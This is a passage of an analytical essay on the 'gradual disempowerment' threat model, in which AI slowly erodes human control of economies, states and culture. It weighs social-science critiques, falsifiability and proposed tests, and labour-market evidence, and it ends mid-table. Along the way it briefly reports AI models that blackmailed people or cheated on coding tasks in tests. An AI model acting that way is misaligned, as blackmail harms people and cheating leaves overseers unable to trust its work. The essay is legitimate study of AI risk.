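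Young also offers an answer to Krueger's worry about excusing people. She separates blame for a past wrong from responsibility for changing a harmful process. Everyone who takes part in the process shares that responsibility, and people with more power over it are expected to do more. On this view, an AI company could not excuse itself by pointing to its rivals, because taking part in the race makes it responsible. Structural risk researchers have no account of responsibility this well developed.

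AI ethics researchers have asked similar questions about current systems. Pratyusha Kalluri argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that AI safety researchers often treat such topics, including private concentration of power, as marginal.

### Who cites whom

The charge of ignoring earlier work is fairest against Kulveit and colleagues, who cite neither Winner nor Young. They do cite the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Charles Tilly, the historian of printing Elizabeth Eisenstein and the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, so they had read well beyond computer science.

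The charge is much weaker against Kasirzadeh. She doesn't discuss Winner or Young either, but she cites Kate Crawford's book on AI and power, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of biased face analysis, and an article on trading algorithms from *Social Studies of Science*, one of the main STS journals. She builds her accumulative scenario from the harms that AI ethics researchers study, and she calls the usual separation of ethical and existential risks epistemically unsound.

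Dafoe is another exception. In 2015, four years before his article with Zwetsloot, he published a paper on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, another leading STS journal.

Omitting Winner and Young doesn't make any claim about AI false. Jedlička, who accuses others of using social science superficially, cites Winner but not Young. By omitting both, Kulveit and colleagues lost arguments they could have used. Winner and Young both ask who gains from a process that nobody controls, and critics such as Davidson pressed Kulveit and colleagues hardest on this question.

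### Is the thesis deterministic?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly questions whether gradual scenarios portray society accurately. He credits them with considering economies, cultures and states together, and says that attention to technology helps identify hard limits on what AI can do. But he calls the scenarios technologically deterministic. Technological determinism can be strong, in which case society has no influence on technology, or weak, in which case society has some influence but technical momentum has more.

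*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) notes that social scientists largely reject technological determinism, while *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) finds it dominant in computing. The strong form of determinism does not fit Kulveit and colleagues, because they blame competition between firms and states, which is a social cause, and propose remedies, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. The weak form fits better, because they write far more about how AI affects institutions than about how institutions might shape it.

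Jedlička cites Dafoe's 2015 paper when he defines determinism, but that paper defends part of the idea. Dafoe argued that whether determinism holds depends partly on scale. A historian who follows one factory for five years will see people making choices about a machine, while one who compares rival states over centuries may find that economic and military competition left them few choices. Kulveit and colleagues discuss the paper and make a similar argument from competition. The determinist label therefore does little to settle their dispute with Jedlička, which is largely about how strong competition is.

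### Pushing back

Jedlička goes too far in saying that feedback in both scenarios takes "exclusively the form of positive feedback", meaning feedback that reinforces the risk. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and in a note she asks how researchers could tell when negative feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process". Kulveit and colleagues consider whether a healthy state or culture could correct a failing economy, and give reasons to doubt it.

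A better version of the charge is that both mention resistance but give it little chance of succeeding. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens who resist surveillance get more of it, companies block the taxes that would have paid for a basic income, and riots make the final crisis worse. She assumes that resistance fails in order to show how a collapse could happen, so her story cannot also be evidence that it would fail.

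Jedlička thinks both accounts treat people as onlookers because they leave out how people interpret events and come into conflict. People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their layoffs may organise against it even if their managers had other reasons for the cuts. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The division could deepen as some people grow attached to AI companions and others rebel against systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

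He also objects to the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He expects the European Union's welfare states to cushion job losses, the Chinese Communist Party to control deployment and public discussion, and the United States to leave more to companies. Early political decisions can also have lasting effects, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railways with different track widths.

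This is a good objection to any single timetable but a weaker one to the predicted outcome, because competition could push countries towards that outcome by different routes. Jedlička himself gives a reason to expect this when he says a handful of American corporations, with their financial and government backers, control leading AI research.

### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička argues from history that people are unlikely to accept disempowerment quietly. He treats his cases as aids to thinking and does not claim that AI will repeat them, but some support his argument better than others.

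The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička says they were protesting against power looms, but that was true mostly in Lancashire. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, they broke stocking frames, which had existed for two centuries, because they objected to low pay and shoddy goods. This supports his broader claim that people often react more to how employers use a machine than to the machine itself. But Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the textile industry went on mechanising.

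The Swing Riots turned out differently. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, mostly in the autumn of 1830. The authorities executed 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites, concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. They considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century. Labour was so cheap that threshing machines saved farmers little money, so farmers lost little by giving them up.

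The riots also affected politics. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Reform Act the next year, though it did not give the labourers the vote.

Printing is the weakest of the three cases. Jedlička uses it to show that inventions act as catalysts, since the press helped to spread the Reformation and, he thinks, contributed to later wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same historian, Eisenstein. The case shows that a technology can contribute to enormous conflict, but neither the conflict nor the Catholic authorities' lists of forbidden books stopped printing.

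None of these people stopped a technology that gave its users a large advantage. Nuclear power would have been a better example for Jedlička, because Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023 after decades of protest, even though they still produced electricity. But other countries kept their reactors, and some were building more.

### Whether resistance would come in time

Kulveit and colleagues have a reply to this, which Jedlička mentions. They do discuss unrest, but they argue that AI would weaken it, because a government with automated security forces need not worry that its police will refuse orders. The Luddites faced 12,000 soldiers, who all had to be willing to obey. On this argument, the process that gives people a reason to resist also makes their resistance less effective.

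Jedlička points to existing resistance, such as hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. His best example is the screenwriters, whose new contract said that studios could not require them to use AI. They won this because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that source of influence. Jedlička notes that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier ones, but organising well helps workers less when their employer can replace them.

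So a great deal depends on timing. If pay rises for a while before it collapses, as in Kulveit and colleagues' wage model, most workers would have serious complaints only once strikes could no longer hurt their employers.

Jedlička's most original idea, the "social singularity", suggests a way out of this trap. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as the point at which systems begin rapidly improving themselves. A social singularity is a break in social life caused by people expecting that threshold, and it may come first. Protests and delays count only if they are strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI. The screenwriters acted on an expectation, since AI had not yet taken most of their work. If whole societies did the same, they would act while they still had influence, and predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

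The idea needs more work, because Jedlička gives no measure of how strong a reaction has to be and allows that it could speed AI up as well as slow it down. He accepts that nobody can predict its timing, and that a revolt suppressed by a government could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. That is a large concession, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that waiting makes resistance harder. Jedlička has shown that people will probably fight back, but not that they would do so early enough.

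### Values and evidence

The two traditions also start from different judgments about the present. Kulveit and colleagues count today's economies and states as fairly well aligned, whether or not they are just. Young would ask about Sandy, who already has almost no say over the housing market. For people like her, "humanity losing influence" may describe other people's loss. A defender can reply that Sandy at least has a vote and a wage, and would be worse off without them. That seems right, but protecting human influence in general is still not enough for anyone who thinks its present distribution is unjust.

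Researchers also disagree about whose worries matter most. Kasirzadeh suggests that many prominent writers on existential risk hold views such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, and that some AI ethics researchers find these views objectionable or irrelevant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and judge each project on its merits. This would put both groups in one field, but they would still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against present harm.

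They disagree about evidence for a different reason. Jedlička observes that gradual scenarios are built by looking for general laws and extending current trends, whereas historians also study the particular events that interrupt trends. To find out whether people were losing control, an STS researcher would probably go to one welfare office that had begun using AI, watch how its staff used or ignored the system's advice, and ask claimants what had changed. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably worry that such a study would be falsely reassuring, since the office still needs its staff and their argument is about what happens once staff are no longer needed. But people still matter in every case available to study now, so researchers who rejected all such cases would have none left.

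## Whether the claims can be proved wrong

A defender of gradual disempowerment could dismiss a reassuring study of a welfare office by saying it was done too early. If defenders can dismiss every possible study with a similar objection, the thesis is unfalsifiable.

### Popper and Mayo

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers watching the eclipse of 1919 could have found that the prediction was wrong. Popper thought the psychological theories of his day could not be proved wrong in this way. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. A follower of Alfred Adler could say that both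 men felt inferior and needed to prove themselves. Popper concluded that being able to explain whatever happens is a weakness in a theory, because a scientific theory must rule something out.

That is a low bar, since even "the world economy will not vanish by 2030" meets it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing sets a higher one: a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) applies this idea to software that predicts which applicants will do well at a university. The software should predict success better than it predicts an applicant's race or gender, and Coston designed the test so that software without this property will rarely pass. In her admissions example, the software passed for gender but not for race.

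Popper also noticed that some claims can be confirmed but never refuted. Someone who says that sea serpents exist will be proved right if a fisherman catches one, but can't be proved wrong because there is always more sea to search. Kulveit and colleagues' main conclusion, that incremental AI progress *could* lead to a permanent loss of human influence, has the same form. If this hasn't happened by 2100, it still could happen later. The claim may well be true, but nobody can test it until someone adds a date and a quantity.

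### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025) makes the best-known recent charge of this kind, against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI systems trained by current methods will have alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, who wrote the paper, co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and they say critics tell them it will destroy the world.

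Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares list some evidence, including models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks in tests. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so this behaviour fits human-like motives better than alien ones. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because a model could be acting. They say the same reasoning would imply that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

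The essay is about sudden takeover and doesn't discuss gradual disempowerment, but two of its points apply to both. A theory about fully automated societies should also predict something about partly automated ones. And prosperity could hide a loss of control, just as the cookies in the essay's example could hide a plot, and in both cases we need evidence of what is hidden.

Other parts of the essay don't apply to the gradual thesis, and some even support it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers get only one try, because an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone leaves no time to learn from mistakes. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which people can notice problems and correct them. Kulveit and colleagues already assume intermediate stages, so researchers should be able to check the gradual thesis along the way. The thesis also relies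 on how existing economies and states behave, which people can study today.

Barnett's own forecast is also untested. He considers it more or less the default that humans will live comfortably on less than 1% of world income, but nobody can observe this yet.

### Forecasting something that has never happened

Barnett and colleagues' *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic. If a dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, its absence today tells us little. This is fair, but it only protects an argument from one kind of evidence against it and doesn't show that the premises are true.

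A forecast can be reasonable before anyone sees the event, as the history of the ozone layer shows. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had observed such damage, but the warning deserved attention because people could check its parts separately. Laboratories had measured the relevant reactions, and researchers could look for chlorine compounds high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

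Some critics conclude that a risk can be ignored because claims about it can't be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument as saying that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded because claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science. Tyler Cowen argued more cautiously that nobody can foresee such futures, and that a nine-part argument built on eight new concepts should make people suspicious. In reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accuses him of treating uncertainty as if it were safety. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* similarly objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them less priority.

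The reply works against anyone who concludes that the risk is negligible. But Cowen's suspicion of long arguments has some force, because the thesis has six steps. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. That is still a very serious risk of catastrophe, though far from a certainty. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a forum discussion, makes the more useful point that evidence can change the probability of a claim even when nothing could refute it outright.

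### Sorting the six claims

The six steps are not equally hard to test.

| Claim | When researchers can test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it | Now | Policy already ignores what most citizens want |
| 2. They do so partly because they need people | Now, using history | Societies that needed people less treated them no worse |
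| 3. Human influence weakens when AI does the work | Only where AI has replaced much human work | People there keep their influence |
| 4. AI pursues rewards that are bad for people more effectively than humans do | Partly now | AI-run services harm their users no more than human-run ones |
| 5. Drift in one system worsens drift in the others | Only after one system has drifted | The damage stays where it began |
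| 6. Humans lose control for good | Too late | A recovery |

Some people already dispute the opening claim. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks how anyone has determined that civilisation is organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page have evidence on part of this. They compared what Americans wanted on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did afterwards. After allowing for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect. Other researchers replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things, so the middle class often gets its way anyway. The dispute matters because people who already have little influence have less of it to lose.

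History could prove the second claim wrong, which is a strength. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud says that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But American cotton planters needed the people they enslaved, and those people's lives were terrible. A defender can answer that the planters at least had a reason to keep them alive, and that things could be worse without one. This supports only a much weaker claim, that being needed protects people from extermination. To explain votes and welfare states, a defender must also say when being needed gives people bargaining power, which is presumably when they can refuse to work or fight.

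The fourth claim is partly testable because people already use AI at work. Researchers could follow up the suggestion in *Who's in Charge?* by comparing the work of human-only teams and human-AI teams, and checking whether the more successful teams express different values.

The sixth and last claim is that people's loss of influence would be permanent. Researchers can measure how much influence people have at one time. To establish the permanent loss that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes, they would have to know that every later attempt at recovery will fail, and by the time they knew that, the knowledge would be of little use. The earlier claims are still worth testing because the argument for the sixth depends on them. If societies keep serving people they no longer need, that argument fails, even though nobody has tested permanence.

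### When good news fits too

Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity may "mask" the loss of influence. People could lose influence while output booms, entertainment and public services improve and, as in the paper's wage model, pay rises. Sahoo describes a future in which elections continue but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend, so that over thirty years democracy survives in form only.

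The thesis seems to fit opposite outcomes. Poverty would support it, and so, apparently, would wealth, since the thesis expects wealth in the early stages. The same goes for a coup and a well-run election. Popper objected to Freud's and Adler's theories for much the same reason.

Claiming that apparent well-being hides a problem isn't always a mistake. A person can feel well while their blood pressure rises, and a doctor can check this with a blood pressure monitor. The claim that prosperity masks disempowerment needs a similar measurement, one that would give a different result if people were keeping control.

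Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change belief, makes the problem exact. Let $T$ be the thesis and $R$ a rival on which people keep control through votes, taxes and share ownership, and suppose that one of the two is true. After an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The last fraction does all the work. Suppose someone starts by giving each view a 50% chance, and the numbers below are illustrative.

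- The economy grows quickly while labour's share of income falls. This has a probability of 0.8 under the thesis and 0.7 under the rival. Belief in the thesis rises from 50% to about 53%.
- Labour's share falls sharply, and fifteen years later the state still responds to ordinary voters as well as it did before. This has a probability of 0.2 under the thesis and 0.7 under the rival. Belief falls from 50% to about 22%.

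It would take nine or ten independent observations like the first to cancel one like the second. Under the rule, a defender also can't count every outcome as support. The probabilities of growth and its absence must add up to 1, so if growth has a probability of 0.8 under the thesis, its absence has a probability of 0.2. If its absence has a probability of 0.3 under the rival, seeing no growth should lower belief in the thesis from 50% to 40%. If growth and its absence are each as probable under the thesis as under the rival, neither is evidence for one over the other.

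Mayo's approach isn't based on Bayes' rule, but it leads to a similar conclusion here. If the rival is true, looking for growth would expose the thesis's error only 30% of the time, while looking at the state's responsiveness would expose it 70% of the time.

Several popular indicators fail this test. The survival of elections is one, since Kenworthy observes in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* that countries with a GDP per head above $10,000 have hardly ever lost an established democracy. Falling wages are another, since *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages and still rejects much of the thesis.

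### The metrics Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues do suggest things to measure. For the economy, they would track labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content created mostly by AI, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems become. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether humans can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

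They expect measurement to be difficult, partly because nobody has an outside reference point for judging whether a whole society serves its people. They also leave open how far human influence can fall before it is critically weakened, and until someone finds those thresholds, a reader can't tell whether a given figure is alarming. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that each loss of control may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking the same systems over many years.

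Most of the proposed metrics measure how much people use AI rather than how much control they have. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this complaint, noting that programmers who let AI write all their code may be as much in charge as before. It suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and checking whether they can still predict what a system will do. Its most practical idea is to send human reviewers AI decisions that they ought to reject and see whether they notice. A commenter pointed out that this test would miss cases where a reviewer spots the error but stays silent for fear of liability, or where the organisation responds too slowly.

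The better political measure is whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes, because a rival view can predict a different result. Political scientists have studied this question for years. Democracy and Autocracy's *Unequal Democracies* (2024) includes an article by Jonas Pontusson on unequal responsiveness across countries and periods.

### Disconfirmation conditions

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not name in advance any observation that would lower confidence in its thesis. Sahoo's proposed indicators come closer, but they are designed to detect the process, and a failure to detect it counts against the theory only if the theorist has said when the indicators should have detected it. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts the probability of stable autocracy above 50% and promises to list specific ways the post could be wrong, which is good practice.

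Ova goes further in his theory of why capitalism persists, stating six falsification conditions and setting a time limit for one of them. It would count against his theory if a society replaced market prices with another system that lasted a century without collapsing or bringing prices back. He admits that he chose a century after seeing that the Soviet system lasted only sixty-two years, but says that publishing the figure commits him to it next time. The time limit matters. Nobody now alive will be able to check the prediction in *Is democracy a fad* that democracy will probably recede within several centuries.

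Defenders of gradual disempowerment could commit to conditions such as the following. The thresholds are open to argument, but they should be debated before the results come in.

**Responsive states.** The third claim can be tested in countries where labour's share of national income falls by at least 15 percentage points between 2025 and 2040. The test would measure the share of policy changes wanted by most middle-income people that the government adopts within four years. If at least five countries qualify and this adoption rate drops by less than five points in most of them, confidence in the claim should fall. National income would have to exclude accounting effects like Ireland's in 2015, when multinational companies moved assets there and labour's share dropped although Ireland needed its workers as much as ever.

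A defender could reply that a 15-point fall leaves the economy still dependent on people, or that institutions take a generation to decay. Both replies are reasonable, and the prediction can be revised to specify a larger fall or a later date. A harder reply to deal with is that AI systems had shaped what voters wanted, so the state was following AI indirectly. Anyone who intends to use this reply should say beforehand how they would detect that influence.

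**Officials who stay alert.** Starting in 2027, agencies could plant wrong recommendations among those their AI systems give to officials. If, in 2032, officials with five years' experience of the system still caught the errors and got them corrected at a rate within five percentage points of their first-year rate, that would count against Sahoo's prediction that officials gradually lose the ability to challenge AI. A defender could say that officials who know about the planted errors pay unusual attention, or that five years is too short. The agencies could answer the first point by running the test unannounced in some offices. If the result held, the defender could still argue that, under competition, an official who catches mistakes may lose her job to a cheaper system that nobody checks.

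**Owners in charge.** By 2045, in economies where labour's share has fallen below 30%, human owners still receive at least 95% of large firms' profits, and shareholders or boards who try to overturn an AI system's major decisions succeed at least 90% of the time. The second condition addresses Kulveit's point that money may belong to someone in name only. A defender could reply that owners only try to overturn decisions when they expect to succeed. This is a good reply, and researchers would have to look for owners who wanted a change and didn't ask for it. The result wouldn't reduce the danger of power concentration, because both conditions could easily hold if a few very rich people owned the firms.

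The thesis of Kulveit and colleagues requires that anyone who keeps humans in charge loses out to competitors. Competition would look weaker than the thesis requires if, by 2040, at least five countries had required human decision-makers in banking, courts and large firms for ten years, and their economies had grown within half a percentage point a year of similar countries without the rule. A defender could fairly ask for a smaller gap, because growing half a point a year slower for fifty years would leave a country about 22% poorer than a similar one. They could also say that armies face harsher competition than banks, but they would then need a separate condition for armies.

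**Giving up AI-made media.** In 2018 economists paid a random group of American Facebook users to give it up for four weeks, and the group became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers could repeat this in 2035 with media made mostly by AI, if people by then spend most of their viewing and reading time on it. An improvement below 0.05 standard deviations would suggest that AI was not making culture worse for people in the way Facebook apparently did. This would be the weakest of these tests. A defender of the claim that AI worsens culture could reply that one person's month away shows little about a change that affects everyone at once, and that people may be content with tastes AI has given them.

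No single result would settle the matter. If responsive states and owners in charge each had a probability of 0.2 under the thesis and 0.7 under the rival, and were independent, finding both would lower belief in the thesis from 50% to about 8%. But the two findings would come largely from the same countries, so belief should fall by less. Both also count only after a large fall in labour's share. If that never happens, they can't test the thesis, although the forecast that AI will replace human labour would look less likely every year.

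Critics should also say what would change their minds. One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues tried to derive predictions about today's world from the thesis and said they came out wrong. This is a useful test, and it can be applied to critics' views too. One of the LessWrong reader's three conditions more or less commits them to becoming much more worried if a major economy grants AI strong property rights in the 2030s without good evidence that AI systems share human values.

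## Attributing changes in society to AI

Suppose that by 2040 labour's share of national income has fallen by 15 percentage points and governments have become less responsive to ordinary voters. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis would blame AI. Others would blame trade, ageing populations or a long recession, and all of these explanations might be partly right. Settling the matter would require knowing what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

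### Why slow changes are hard to attribute

Researchers can't test AI's effect on a whole economy the way doctors test a drug, by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. People in most rich countries could use ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, so there is no comparison group without access. Researchers who studied oil and democracy could at least compare countries that had oil with countries that didn't.

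Other things were changing at the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022. American companies could no longer immediately deduct research and software costs from their taxable income. Many firms were making remote work permanent, and students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted were starting to look for jobs.

Changes in society can also lead to AI adoption, rather than result from it. A company that has already cut its staff may buy AI tools to do the missing work, and a government that already ignores its citizens may be more likely to adopt AI surveillance. Someone who only compares users of AI with non-users could then blame AI for something that came before it.

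Finally, the effects of AI on one group can spill over to another. A graduate who can't find a junior programming job because of AI may become a care worker instead. If researchers measure AI's effect by comparing employment in the two occupations, they count her twice, because programming has one fewer worker and care work has one more than they would have had without AI.

### Difference-in-differences

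Economists often handle these problems with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Imagine a city where 100 young people work in call centres, which chatbots can partly replace, and 100 work in warehouses, which chatbots barely affect. Four years after chatbots arrive, 85 work in call centres and 95 in warehouses. The method treats the warehouses' loss as what would have happened to the call centres anyway:

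$$(85-100)-(95-100)=-10$$

If call centres lose fifteen jobs and the comparison group loses five, the estimate is that chatbots eliminated ten call-centre jobs. The comparison removes the effect of a recession that eliminated five jobs in both groups, but not the effect of a shock that hits only call centres, such as a company moving them overseas.

The method therefore assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without chatbots. Researchers can't check this directly, so they compare the groups' trends in earlier years. If call centres had already been losing two more workers a year than warehouses, eight of the ten jobs would probably have gone anyway.

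### The Stanford payroll study

The most closely watched evidence about AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or help with, then tracks employment in each group by age.

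Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers, who serve as a second comparison group, showed no comparable gap. If customers had stopped wanting what an occupation produced, employment among its older workers should have fallen too. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it hardly changed when they allowed for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do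 tasks for them rather than help them do the tasks themselves.

None of this excludes a shock that hits young office workers in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that they are not estimating a causal effect, and they report three results that weaken the case for one:

- **Education:** in firms they could follow since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This shrank to 9 points when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation.
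- **Earlier trends:** exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and were losing that advantage before ChatGPT appeared.
- **Other data:** between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagreed most about education, health and public administration.

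If graduates' jobs suffered because the pandemic had damaged their schooling, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is more accurate. But AI may have hurt graduates more because it is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education hides some of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to the objection about earlier trends by noting that jobs exposed to AI had returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. The later fall is therefore unlikely to be just a return to normal, though a decline that was already underway could have continued past the pre-pandemic position.

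Spillovers also make the 19% harder to interpret. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed groups. If three of those 57 had taken less exposed jobs instead and nothing else had changed, employment would have fallen by 5% in the exposed groups and grown by 7% in the others. That is a relative shortfall of about 11%, even though all 100 people would still have been working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between groups, but that measure misses people who would have started in an exposed job and never got one. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

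### The remote work explanation

Remote work could hurt young office workers in particular, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this explanation in *The Broken Ladder*, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

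It is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work because both affect mostly the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank among the most affected by both, and electricians and janitors among the least. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

Lambert and Schindler used difference-in-differences, comparing occupations by their degree of exposure instead of dividing them into two groups. When they considered AI alone, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average saw the junior share of its new hires fall by an extra 1.34 percentage points after 2022. The equivalent estimate for remote work alone was 1.69 points. When they included both, the estimate for remote work fell only slightly, to 1.42, while the estimate for AI dropped to 0.41. They also found that firms that had advertised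 remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations.

This is good evidence that researchers studying AI exposure can mistake the effects of remote work for effects of AI. It doesn't show that AI had no effect, and Lambert and Schindler don't claim that it does. Their results concern the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so they wouldn't show a fall in hiring that affected both equally or came later. Remote work also has an advantage as a predictor, because their main measure of it is based on what employers offered, while their main measure of AI is based on what AI could do in principle. They partly dealt with this by trying a measure based on how people use AI, and remote work still predicted the decline better.

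Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams' results may differ partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used seniority levels derived from job titles and work histories.

David Deming, a Harvard economist interviewed for OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. But his newsletter piece, Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, also suggests that remote work and AI act together, because remote work turned routine office tasks into something machines could read. If so, there may be no correct way to divide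 the job losses between them. Suppose remote work alone would have eliminated two junior jobs at a firm and AI alone one, but the two together eliminated ten, so that seven of the losses required both causes.

Studies of recent graduates mostly suggest that AI isn't the cause of their rising unemployment. According to OPB, the New York Fed found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. According to Temple University (2026), a working paper by its economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI. This comparison suggests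 that something else is weakening the labour market for everyone, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates.

Another approach is to measure who actually uses AI instead of guessing from occupations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes the evidence on employment as mixed, mentions a Danish study that linked surveys to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and the ones that do may already be doing better. Spillovers can also hide harm here. If a firm with AI takes customers from a firm without it, the second firm may cut jobs, and AI will look harmless or even good for employment.

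### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

While the young-worker studies are about job loss, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looked for people who were, in a sense, losing themselves to a chatbot. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A chatbot that confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort her beliefs about reality. A user who asks a chatbot to decide who is right and wrong in her life risks having her value judgments distorted, and one who sends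 the messages it writes without changing them risks acting against her own values.

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates were low:

| What the authors looked for | Share of conversations |
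|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
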